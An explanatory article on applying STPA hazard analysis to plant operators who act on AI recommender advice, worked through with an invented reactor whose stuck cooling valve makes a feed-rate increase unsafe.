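# STPA for industrial operators who act on AI recommendations

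## Safety as a control problem: the ideas behind STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the method in the early 2010s, according to *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. People and programs can lose control of a process when a part breaks, but also when every part works.

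That makes the method relevant to a growing number of industrial plants, where software called a recommender proposes an action and an operator decides whether to carry it out. An operator who acts on a proposal without knowing the true state of the process can cause an accident even if every instrument works, the software runs as written and the operator follows the procedure. An investigator looking for the failed component will probably conclude that it was the operator. An analyst using STPA instead tries to find out what the operator needed to know and why that information was missing.

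STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's general account of how accidents happen. Analysts use STPA before an accident, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which is also based on STAMP, to work out what went wrong after a loss.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Many older hazard analyses divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions this method requires: the components operate independently, they behave the same way alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops among them, and their interactions can be examined two at a time. These conditions held well enough for electromechanical equipment. They fit software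 badly, because software does not wear out or stop at random, and it can be dangerous even when it does what its developers wrote.

To engineers, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A component that meets a bad requirement has therefore not failed. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its landing legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent also produced spurious signals, which were normal, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software engineers had also chosen to start the program early, to even out the load on the processor. The program registered the spurious signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software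 both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have saved the lander.

Operators can also be reliable without being safe. Leveson points out that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and that an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened because operators followed their training. Following an instruction, including an AI recommendation, is only as safe as the instruction is in the circumstances.

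Leveson and Thomas also describe a 2012 airliner accident in Moscow that involved both people and software. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway. They are dangerous in the air, so an interlock blocks them until sensors detect weight on the wheels. The Tupolev touched down softly and a little late, in a crosswind, and the sensors did not register the landing, so the interlock kept the reversers stowed, as designed. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

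The process industry's usual hazard study is HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team works through a plant part by part and considers deviations from the intended operation, such as "no flow" in a pipe. HAZOP covers more than broken equipment, and Leveson regards it as a very powerful technique. But she and Thomas group it with the chain-of-events methods because it uses deviations in place of failures. If a design is dangerous because it behaves exactly as intended, the team has no obvious deviation to start from.

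### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process. The controller may be a person, a program or an organisation, and it learns the state of the process from feedback. If the feedback shows that the pressure in a vessel is too high, for example, the controller acts to lower it.

A controller's process model is its set of beliefs about the process, which it updates from feedback. In a program, the model may be a few stored variables, while a person's is usually called a mental model. Controllers choose their actions based on this model because they have no other access to the process. When the model does not match the process, a controller can reason correctly and still do something dangerous. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), describes how this mismatch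 arises. The model may be flawed from the start, through poor training in a person or a software flaw in a program, or the feedback that updates it may be incorrect, missing or delayed.

The Moscow pilots' model was flawed from the beginning because they assumed the reversers would deploy after touchdown, as they had on every landing the pilots had known. On the Mars Polar Lander, the feedback was wrong because a signal that meant "landed" arrived while the craft was still in the air.

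Missing feedback is harder to notice, and Leveson and Thomas give an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The rudder pedals in her university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same production pedals survived in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it brakes to a halt, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement. Without that cue, pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to. Restoring the cue was a better remedy than retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals. Feedback can also be delayed. An operator who adjusts a process using a laboratory sample taken hours earlier is responding to the plant's past state, not its current one.

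A loss can occur even when the controller's process model is accurate. The controller may still choose a bad action, or a stuck valve may prevent a sound command from taking effect.

Real systems contain many control loops, which analysts draw as a hierarchy with authority running downwards and feedback running up. The hierarchy includes a plant's managers, who control its operators through training, procedures and staffing, and depend on reports from below to understand the plant. Their understanding can be wrong, as anyone's can. An arrow in the drawing means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn that it does not guarantee that anyone will send the command, receive it or obey it. For example, a rule that tells operators when to call a supervisor is a channel, but drawing it does not show that the supervisor will answer.

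A recommender complicates the operator's control loop because it has its own process model, often fed by the same sensors as the operator's screen. If one of those sensors is wrong, the recommendation and the screen will both reflect the error, so the operator's approval adds very little as a check.

### The four steps

An STPA study runs through four steps, and analysts return to earlier ones as they learn more.

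1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system say which losses they will not accept, such as deaths, pollution or a damaged plant. Analysts then identify the hazards, meaning the system states that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. A release of toxic gas is a hazard even on a day when the wind carries it away from the town. Turning a hazard around gives a safety constraint: the plant must not release toxic gas.
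2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. Some flaws show up at this point, for instance a controller who has the authority to act but lacks the information to act safely.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, analysts look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard if a controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or held it for the wrong duration.
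4. **Causal scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller might take each unsafe action, and how a safe action might fail to take effect. The scenarios then become requirements for the design, the procedures and the training.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep causes out of the list of hazards they write in the first step. "Operator is distracted" is a cause, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard has settled on an explanation before the analysis begins. Analysts identify the reasons for an operator's error in the fourth step. Berger finds the official handbook rather vague on this step, so her guide refines it. Because of that vagueness, a good deal depends on the analysts' skill.

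The aviation, defence and automotive industries use STPA widely. Berger notes that automotive and aviation analysts have standards to guide them, while safety engineers in other sectors lack guidance specific to their field. The process industry uses STPA less and mostly stays with HAZOP. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist.

### Recommenders in plants today

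Software now gives process plant operators more advice than it used to, and on more of their work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment. Small predictive models run inside some local controllers. Models at the supervisory level detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. Site-wide models predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations. In December 2025 the agencies placed language models mostly in the business layers, away from the controls.

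Optimisers, the most routine kind of recommender, look for the setting that gives the best yield or the lowest cost. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes Aramco's Demulsifier Optimiser, which predicts several measures of crude-oil quality and calculates in real time how much of a separating chemical to add. It is partly meant to get around the limits of laboratory sampling. It shortens the feedback delay, but the plant then relies on predicted values between measurements.

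Other systems give early warning of trouble or help diagnose it. Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. BIC Magazine reported preliminary results in which the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. That is a useful margin in a control room, but five events are too few to show how often its forecasts are wrong. In September 2026, ControlRooms launched a set of AI agents for chemical and energy plants, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. The agents learn the normal pattern across thousands of process variables, flag departures from it before conventional alarms sound, and help staff resolve the problem.

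Language models can also write out a course of action. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an operator's assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its advice included moves in 5% increments, 30-second holds and a list of temperatures to watch. It also flagged readings that could not be right, such as negative flow rates. In STPA terms, a recommender that checks its own feedback can correct errors in a process model as well as inherit them.

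Faults that nobody planned for are a natural target for such assistants. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) observes that recovery from faults still relies heavily on operators, who have to combine information from alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends to find a safe way to avoid a shutdown. In its framework, a language model proposes the recovery action and a separate validator checks every proposal before it is carried out. *OperAItor* (2026) describes two forms such a check can take, either a simulation of the action's consequences or a second language model that judges the proposal without a simulator. Either should catch many bad proposals, but a simulation that starts from a false sensor reading can still let a dangerous one through.

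Some products now combine advice with action. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June 2026 as a platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, and demonstrated it live at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. Indian Chemical News reported that early pilots suggested the platform could predict abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. Honeywell planned to sell it from the third quarter of 2026. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026), a longer version of the announcement, presents the platform as a response to the retirement of experienced staff, meant to let less experienced operators run plants and to widen each operator's responsibilities.

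That may well improve performance on ordinary days, but it also leaves the people approving the recommendations with less of the knowledge they need to spot a bad one and more equipment to watch while they decide.

Leveson expects the introduction of AI into process control to "exacerbate all of these problems", meaning the problems of operators who once controlled equipment directly and now supervise automation. Their work requires problem-solving that no step-by-step procedure can capture, and they make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the system. Her prediction about AI is a single sentence that extends an argument about earlier automation, and she offers no data on AI to support it. Clear explanations of the AI's recommendations might reduce the confusion instead.

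CISA and its partners similarly warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The first risk is close to what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. The agencies add that models may be hard to understand, which makes their errors hard to diagnose, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. How much protection that human provides depends on whether they can learn the state of the process from a source other than the AI.

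## Finding the unsafe control actions of an operator who follows advice

An example of what STPA can find comes from *Integrating SKM and STPA for Human-Centred Optimization of Sustainable AI-Driven Enterprise Systems*, in which Letouzé, André and colleagues (2026) describe an operator in a partly automated plant who carries out a recommender's instruction without questioning it. The operator trusts the software too much and has no feedback on the actual state of the process. The paper calls this an "Unsafe Control Action, resulting from an incomplete process model". A process model is incomplete when it lacks a variable or state on which the safety of an action depends.

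The scenario is one paragraph long and supports a wider proposal to combine STPA with a way of recording experienced operators' knowledge. The researchers name no plant or hazard in it, and they collected no data. They write that their theoretical analysis shows the combination is an effective way to make industrial AI systems more resilient, but one imagined case can't show that.

An operator could realistically overlook a problem that an AI system does not flag, or act on its incorrect advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias has led people to make both errors in settings such as aviation. That evidence comes from systems without AI, but the report also cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. An STPA analyst has to look for both errors, because an operator can cause a hazard by failing to act as well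 as by acting.

Letouzé and colleagues' one-line diagnosis also merges two steps of the method. An unsafe control action (UCA) is an action in a particular context, and analysts look for it in the third step. The incomplete process model is a cause of the UCA, so it belongs in the fourth. Leveson and Thomas warn against mixing the two, using the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. The context must give the true state of the system, not the controller's belief about it, so "Provides the brake command during a normal takeoff" is a proper UCA but "Provides the brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" is not.

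Analysts later turn each UCA into a rule, and a UCA that contains a belief produces a useless rule. Nobody can obey "do not apply the advice while you wrongly believe that the cooling works", because people who hold a wrong belief do not know that it is wrong. Such a UCA also excludes other explanations for the same action. An operator might know that the cooling is weak and apply the advice anyway because a manager insists, or might type the wrong number.

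"Without questioning it" is not a context either, because applying good advice unquestioned does no harm, and an operator who carefully examines bad advice and then approves it still creates the hazard.

### An invented reactor

This example uses an invented reactor, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Feed flows continuously into a stirred vessel that holds 10 tonnes of liquid. The feed reacts as soon as it enters, and each cubic metre releases 300 megajoules (MJ) of heat. An automatic temperature controller opens and closes a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around the vessel. At a feed rate of 4.0 m³/h, the reaction releases 1,200 MJ an hour, or 333 kW. The cooling removes heat at the same rate, so the temperature stays steady.

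The recommender's task is to raise output, and it advises 5.0 m³/h, at which the reaction would release 417 kW. The recommender assumes that the cooling valve can open far enough to remove 450 kW, which would be enough for 5.4 m³/h. On that assumption the advice is sound. But the valve is stuck at its present opening, so the cooling cannot rise above 333 kW. The operator's display shows the position that the temperature controller commanded, not the valve's actual position.

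If the operator applies the advice, the reactor gains 83 kW more heat than it loses, or 300 MJ an hour. The contents have a specific heat of 3 kJ/kg K, so warming all 10 tonnes by one kelvin (K) takes 30 MJ:

rate of rise = (heat released − heat removed) ÷ (mass × specific heat) = (1,500 − 1,200 MJ/h) ÷ 30 MJ/K = 10 K per hour

The contents start 15 K below the temperature at which they begin to decompose and give off gas. The operator therefore has 90 minutes.

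Unlike the Mars Polar Lander, this plant has a broken part, the stuck valve. A study of the valve or the advice alone could easily miss the danger, because the stuck valve is harmless as long as the feed stays at 4.0 m³/h, and the advice would be harmless if the valve worked.

The calculation holds the cooling at 333 kW, but a real jacket removes more heat as the contents get hotter. If the cooling water began 40 K colder than the contents, the extra cooling would stop the temperature rise after about 10 K, which is within the margin. The calculation also assumes that product leaves as fast as feed arrives and that the feed is as warm as the contents. Cooler feed would slow the rise.

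Other simplifications make the example look safer than a real plant. Feed that does not react at once can build up in the vessel and keep releasing heat after the operator stops the flow. Many reactions also speed up as they warm. STPA does not quantify these effects, so the analyst needs a heat balance from a process engineer to know which contexts are dangerous.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

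In the first step, the reactor's stakeholders choose death or injury (L-1) and damage to the plant (L-2) as the losses to prevent. Two hazards can lead to these losses.

- H-1: The reactor's contents exceed their temperature limit [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The reactor's contents become cold enough to set solid in the vessel [L-2].

The contents solidify 40 K below their working temperature. The square brackets show which losses each hazard can lead to, as is usual in STPA. The list leaves out "The cooling valve sticks" because that is a cause rather than a hazard.

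The safety constraint for H-1 is that the contents must stay below their temperature limit. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard has already occurred. If the contents exceed the limit, the plant must detect this and limit the harm. Neither constraint requires a position sensor on the valve, because naming a solution at this stage could lead designers to overlook a better one, such as measuring the flow of cooling water.

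The second step is to draw the control structure. In words, from the top down, the reactor's looks like this:

- The shift supervisor can order the operator to change or stop the feed, and learns about the process from the operator's reports.
- The operator sets the feed rate, can stop the feed, and sets the target for the temperature controller. The display gives the operator the feed flow, the temperature of the contents and the commanded position of the cooling valve.
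- The temperature controller opens and closes the cooling valve, using the measured temperature as feedback.
- The reactor, at the bottom, is the controlled process.

Even this short description shows that nothing in the structure informs the operator of the cooling capacity. Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. An aircraft's crew, for example, must switch off the automatic brake unit if it malfunctions, so the design has to report the unit's faults to them. The reactor's operator must keep the heat released below the heat that the cooling can remove, and so needs to know the cooling capacity.

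A vague label could easily have hidden the gap. The handbook tells analysts not to write just "Status" on a feedback arrow when they know what information it carries. An arrow labeled "valve status" would seem to meet the operator's need, but "commanded valve position" shows that the arrow carries the temperature controller's own command back to the operator.

### Where the recommender belongs

The recommender is still missing from the structure. An analyst could model it as a controller, with an arrow pointing down to the operator, or as a source of information, with an arrow coming in from the side.

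Leveson and Thomas offer some tests for who controls whom. A controller makes purposeful decisions to reach a goal, typically supervises what it controls, and has authority over it. Being able to trigger a response is not enough to make someone a controller. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control.

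The recommender only partly meets these tests. It selects feed rates to reach a goal, as a controller would, but it has no authority over the operator, who can reject any proposal. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, defines a control action as a constraint that a controller puts on the controlled process. Advice that operators almost always follow comes close to such a constraint in practice, even if they are formally free to reject it.

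Analysts have modelled advisory software as a controller before. In *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA* (2023), Dugan, Skjetne and colleagues analysed software that suggests evasive turns to a ship's officer but cannot directly control the ship. Its stability computer calculates how far the rudder can turn without endangering the ship's stability.

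The researchers treated these rudder limits as a control action and found six ways they could be unsafe. Limits that are too lenient could let the ship capsize, and limits that are too strict could prevent it from turning away from a collision. In one causal scenario, the officer overestimates the ship's stability at the start of the voyage, and the software calculates limits that are too lenient because it relies on the officer's figure and cannot measure the true value. The reactor's recommender has the same weakness because its calculation depends on a cooling capacity that nobody has measured. The precedent is only partial because the stability computer sends its limits to other software, not directly to the officer.

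Berger goes further and treats the supply of data as a control action. In her example, a traffic control system sends environmental data to a driverless work machine. She identifies two useful UCAs, in which the system sends no data in extraordinary conditions or sends it too late for the machine to adjust. Her entry for cases where sending data is itself unsafe is less useful, because it describes a badly adjusted drive command instead. Data alone does not specify what the machine should do, so it is harder to say how sending it would be unsafe. A recommendation such as "5.0 m³/h" is much closer to a command.

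If the analyst models the reactor's recommender as a controller, the third step produces UCAs for the software itself:

- The recommender advises 5.0 m³/h while the cooling can remove only 333 kW [H-1].
- The recommender does not advise a lower feed rate while the reaction releases more heat than the cooling removes [H-1].
- The recommender advises a lower feed rate too late for the operator to act before the contents reach the limit [H-1].
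- The recommender keeps "5.0 m³/h" on the screen after the cooling has weakened [H-1].

If the analyst models the recommender as a source of information, the third step covers only what the operator does. The bad advice appears in the fourth step, as incorrect information that helps explain the operator's action. Leveson and Thomas consider such choices fairly harmless because an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will still find the same scenarios in the fourth step, when examining missing and delayed feedback. That is true if the fourth step is thorough, but Berger found the handbook vague on that step. The second UCA in the list is probably the easiest to miss, because when the recommender gives no advice, there is no message to examine.

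Modelling the recommender as a controller also means that its developers cannot dismiss dangerous advice on the grounds that a person will check it. The operator's approval is a safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record a UCA even when a safeguard might prevent the harm, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case.

A downward arrow from the recommender to the operator can suggest that the operator's job is to obey. The reactor analysis therefore models the recommender as a controller but examines the operator's own actions separately. Software that can change the feed without approval is plainly a controller.

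### The parts of an unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas write each UCA in five parts. The operator's most obvious one, which the rest of the analysis calls UCA-1, looks like this:

| Part | UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Source | The operator |
| Type | gives |
| Control action | the command to set the feed to 5.0 m³/h |
| Context | while the cooling can remove only 333 kW |
| Link to hazard | [H-1] |

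Berger adds a sixth part, a link to the safety constraint that the action violates, so that readers can trace the violation directly.

The context needs the most care. A description of the cooling itself covers a stuck valve, a fouled jacket and unusually warm cooling water. "While the valve is stuck" is too narrow, because the other two could limit the cooling just as much and make the action just as dangerous. Another common mistake is to give the outcome instead of the context, as in "the operator applies the advice, causing an explosion". The operator can't tell from that when not to apply the advice.

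MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture notes from 2016, describes a reactor in which a catalyst starts a heat-producing reaction and water carries off the heat. One UCA is "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open". In that plant the operator only starts and stops the process, and the computer works the valves. In the invented reactor a person gives the dangerous command, but the UCA has the same form. Under the handbook's rule about true states, "not open" must mean that the water valve itself is not open, whatever the computer has commanded.

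A UCA does not have to end in an accident. The operator might notice the temperature rising by 1 K every six minutes and lower the feed again. A real reactor would normally also have an automatic high-temperature shutdown, which the example omits. UCA-1 would belong on the list either way, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

### Four types of unsafe control action

The third step of STPA covers four types of unsafe control action (UCA): the controller does not give an action, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The last type applies only to actions that have a duration.

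In the table below, the analyst applies these types to four things the operator can do with a recommendation. The operator is the source in every entry. "The advice" may be to raise the feed or to cut it.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the advice | Does not apply advice to cut the feed while the reaction releases more heat than the cooling removes [H-1] | UCA-1: sets the feed to 5.0 m³/h while the cooling can remove only 333 kW [H-1] | Applies advice to raise the feed to 5.0 m³/h after the cooling has fallen below the 417 kW it requires [H-1] | Leaves the feed at 5.0 m³/h for more than 90 minutes with the cooling at 333 kW [H-1] |
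| Reject the advice | None found: advice has no effect until the operator applies it | Rejects advice to cut the feed while the reaction releases more heat than the cooling removes [H-1] | None found | Not applicable: a single decision |
| Escalate to the supervisor | Does not call while the feed is at 5.0 m³/h and the cooling at 333 kW [H-1] | Calls and waits for a decision when the contents are minutes from the limit [H-1] | Calls too late for the supervisor to decide before the contents reach the limit [H-1] | Not applicable: a single call |
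| Stop the feed | Does not stop the feed as the contents near the limit, with the feed at 5.0 m³/h and the cooling at 333 kW [H-1] | None found if the stop is short | Stops the feed after the contents have passed the limit [H-1] | Restarts at 5.0 m³/h before the cooling has recovered [H-1]; keeps the feed off for more than an hour with the valve stuck [H-2] |

The scenario of Letouzé and colleagues corresponds to one cell of this table. Several other cells describe an operator who is not overconfident.

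Rejecting advice can be as dangerous as applying it. If the cooling weakens and the recommender correctly advises a cut, a sceptical operator who rejects the advice creates H-1. A rule such as "when in doubt, reject" would prevent UCA-1 but make this unsafe rejection more likely. The empty cell in the same row would also contain a UCA, failing to reject the advice, if the software were designed to apply its advice after a countdown unless the operator objected.

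Escalation is feedback rather than a control action by the handbook's conventions, because a call to the supervisor travels up the control structure. Including it in the table anyway makes the analyst consider a missing or late call as early as the third step. The row also shows that calling for help can be unsafe if the operator waits for an answer when only stopping the feed would help.

Stopping the feed, which looks like the safe choice whenever something seems wrong, is safe here only for a short time. The contents no longer produce heat, but the stuck valve keeps removing 333 kW from them, so they cool by 40 K an hour and set solid after one hour.

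The feed rate is a number, so the operator can also get the amount wrong. For such commands, Leveson and Thomas also check whether the amount could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. An operator who half trusts the recommender might compromise on 4.5 m³/h. The reaction would then release 375 kW, and the temperature would rise by 5 K an hour instead of 10. This would double the time available to three hours, but the contents would still reach the limit.

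### Context tables

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of UCA are provably complete, meaning that no fifth type exists. An analyst who considers all four can still miss a UCA by overlooking a context in which an action is dangerous.

Context tables make that search more systematic. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), which credits the idea to Thomas, describes a separate table for each control action, with one column for each variable in the controller's process model and one row for each combination of values. The analyst then decides for each row whether the action would be hazardous under any of the UCA types.

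The table below simplifies this to a single variable, the true state of the cooling, and shows three choices side by side. The contents start at their working temperature in every row.

| True state of the cooling | Apply the advice: 5.0 m³/h | Reject it: stay at 4.0 m³/h | Stop the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve works and can remove up to 450 kW | Safe: temperature steady | Safe: temperature steady | Safe: valve closes, temperature steady |
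| Valve stuck, removing 333 kW | Unsafe: rises 10 K per hour, reaches the limit in 90 minutes [H-1] | Safe: temperature steady | Unsafe if held: falls 40 K per hour, sets solid in 60 minutes [H-2] |
| Valve stuck further closed, removing 250 kW | Unsafe: rises 20 K per hour, reaches the limit in 45 minutes [H-1] | Unsafe: rises 10 K per hour, reaches the limit in 90 minutes [H-1] | Unsafe if held: falls 30 K per hour, sets solid in 80 minutes [H-2] |

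Applying the advice is safe in the first row and unsafe in the second, although the operator does the same thing in both. The display also looks the same before the operator decides, with a steady temperature and an identical commanded valve position. In the third row, where the flow is 4.0 m³/h, the temperature is already rising, so the operator has a sign that something is wrong.

In the third row, none of the three choices is safe for long. If the operator had no other options, training and care would not help, and the engineers would have to change the design. But the operator can also cut the feed to 3.0 m³/h, a rate that releases exactly the 250 kW that the cooling removes. A table limited to the choices on the recommender's screen, "accept" and "reject", would omit this option.

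Context tables grow quickly. Three cooling states, three starting temperatures and two kinds of advice produce 18 rows for each action. Software such as PASTA (Pragmatic Automated System-Theoretic Process Analysis) can help. PASTA supports both context tables and informal descriptions of context.

A more serious limitation is that the table contains only the variables the analyst thought of. If the analyst took the valve position on the operator's display for the real one, the second row would disappear, and applying the advice would look safe whenever the display showed that the valve had opened. The analyst's model of the plant would then have the same gap as the operator's. Working from the hazards gives some protection. H-1 concerns the temperature of the contents, which depends on the heat released and the heat removed, so the table must include the heat removed whether or not any instrument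 measures it.

Once the list of UCAs is ready, Leveson and Thomas invert each one to get a constraint on the controller. UCA-1 becomes "the operator must not set the feed to 5.0 m³/h while the cooling can remove less than 417 kW". The matching constraint is that the recommender must not advise that rate in the same context. Berger leaves this step until after the causal scenarios because she thinks writing the constraints earlier takes more effort than it is worth.

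For the reactor, the early version is useful because an analyst can immediately compare it with the control structure. The operator cannot reliably obey the constraint because the display does not show how much heat the cooling can remove. The recommender cannot meet its constraint either, as long as its calculation assumes 450 kW.

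## Tracing the causes: feedback, explanation, training and escalation

In the fourth step, the analyst writes causal scenarios, working backwards from UCA-1 to explain why a competent operator would raise the feed when the cooling cannot keep up.

Letouzé and colleagues' causal scenario for their imagined operator is a single sentence that lists a lack of explainability, insufficient training and a lack of escalation rules. All three causes are plausible, but the sentence does not connect any of them to what the operator believed or did. It also omits the lack of feedback, which they cite in the same paragraph as a reason for the operator's action.

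Leveson and Thomas consider this kind of list the most common mistake in the fourth step. An analyst who writes down "sensor failure" and "delayed feedback" as separate items can easily miss how they interact and end up studying single failures, much as the older methods do. A useful scenario is more like a short narrative that shows how the operator's action followed from what the operator knew.

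### Where a cause can lie

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action:

- The controller fails. A computer loses power, for example.
- The control algorithm, meaning the way the controller chooses its actions, is inadequate. In a person this is decision-making, which depends on training, procedures and experience.
- Another controller gives an unsafe input. For the reactor's operator, that would be the recommender's advice.
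- The process model is inadequate. The operator believes that the cooling can increase when it cannot.

A bad control algorithm can cause a UCA even if all the controller's beliefs are correct. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft crew sees a fault indication for the automatic brake unit but leaves the unit on because the procedures do not say to switch it off, so better feedback would not help.

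A process model can be wrong even if every reading is correct. While an aircraft's anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. A brake unit that treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped will not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. Controllers can also ignore a correct reading because they are busy, or because their process model does not include what it measures. For example, an operator who assumes cooling capacity is constant will not look for signs that it has changed.

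When a scenario depends on poor feedback, the analyst has to explain why the feedback was poor, because each cause needs a different remedy. The handbook gives the example of a brake unit that never receives the signal that the aircraft has landed, and notes that "This scenario needs to be finished." The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway without turning fast enough, a filter is delaying the wheel-speed signal, or a sensor has failed.

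Some losses involve no UCA because the controller acts safely but the action does not take effect. The reactor's operator might cut the feed in time, and then the feed valve could jam or another program could restore the old rate. Leveson and Thomas analyse these cases separately. They describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who had set a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open. When he released the interlock several hours later, the door closed in response to the earlier command and killed him.

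The reactor's stuck valve appears in both parts of the analysis. The temperature controller sends a sound command that has no effect, and the operator's process model does not include the fact that the valve is stuck. The assumption that an earlier command worked connects these two problems. The handbook describes this flaw as common, especially when no feedback would show otherwise. The reactor's display builds in the assumption by presenting the command as the valve's position.

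### How people come to act on a wrong belief

The handbook's classes cover both people and programs, so they give limited help with human behaviour. In a master's thesis at MIT, France (2017) proposed an extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, to help analysts understand why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it. The analyst examines what the operator believes, how they formed and updated those beliefs, and how they then chose an action.

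*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) presented an earlier version of the model, from a project between General Motors and MIT in which France took part. Its example is a driver who does not brake when a self-parking car fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may wrongly believe that the system is still on (its state), that it will brake by itself (its behaviour) or that the way is clear (the environment).

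The analyst then looks for what caused the belief. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change or noticed it without understanding it. A louder signal might help in the first case and a clearer message in the second.

A driver with no false beliefs might still not brake because they don't know that the brake works during automatic parking, are trying to switch the system off instead, or are still waiting for it to react.

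In the model, a false belief is also different from a known gap in knowledge. A driver who is sure that no pedestrian is in the way will carry on, while one who knows that they cannot tell may stop to check. To avoid UCA-1, the reactor's operator would only need to realise that the display does not show whether the cooling can increase, even without discovering that the valve is stuck.

The team compared four designs, from a car that only steers itself to one that also brakes, accelerates, changes gear and watches for obstacles. The computer's UCAs rose from 5 in the simplest design to 28 in the most automated, while the driver's hardly changed, at 42, 41, 38 and 44. UCA counts don't measure risk, but there is no sign here that automation left the driver with fewer ways to go wrong. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to pilots recovering from a stall,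 using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident.

An analyst using this model still has to think of the scenarios, and many engineers have no training in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) offers them 113 prompts, each a sentence with blanks for the controller, the action and the feedback. Harrington builds on France's work but focuses mainly on managers, regulators and others above the operator.

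The prompts fall into four classes, which Harrington takes from Thomas:

- The feedback showed the true state, and the controller acted unsafely anyway.
- The feedback did not adequately show the true state.
- The controller acted safely, but the process received something else.
- The process received a safe action and still behaved unsafely.

Several prompts fit the reactor well. One describes a controller who treats an input as a direct sign of the system's status when it is "a measure of a different construct that may not always align". The commanded valve position is such an input. Another describes a controller who "did not have the responsibility to question" the input, which might be true of an operator whose procedure is simply to apply any advice below a certain feed rate. A third includes the sentence "This context was not covered in the training", so an analyst should find out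 whether operators have ever practised with failed cooling.

Harrington tested the prompts on one UCA from an earlier study of home medical tests in the United States. In this UCA, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the tests, acts too late after a manufacturer's product gives a series of wrong results. The earlier study had found six causal scenarios, and the prompts led to eleven more.

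The result is promising, but Harrington writes that the comparison "was not a rigorous validation method". A second look at the same UCA would probably have revealed something new even without prompts, and a regulator's decision is very different from a control-room operator's. Harrington suggests a better test, in which two similar groups analyse the same system and only one has the prompts.

The number of prompts is also a practical problem. The reactor's operator has a dozen UCAs, so a full pass would take 1,356 prompts. Harrington acknowledges that the volume could be overwhelming and that some prompts produce the same scenario twice.

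The aircraft manufacturer Embraer uses a much shorter list. Its *STPA loss scenarios for human-systems integration* (2025), presented at MIT's annual STAMP workshop, has eleven categories, including workload, fatigue, training and complacency, each with template scenarios and example recommendations. The category for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and will do next, has two templates. In one, the operator does not know that an action is necessary, and the example recommendation is training on when to take it. In the other, the operator does not know that a hazardous action has taken place, and the example recommendation is that the system should report whether the action was correct.

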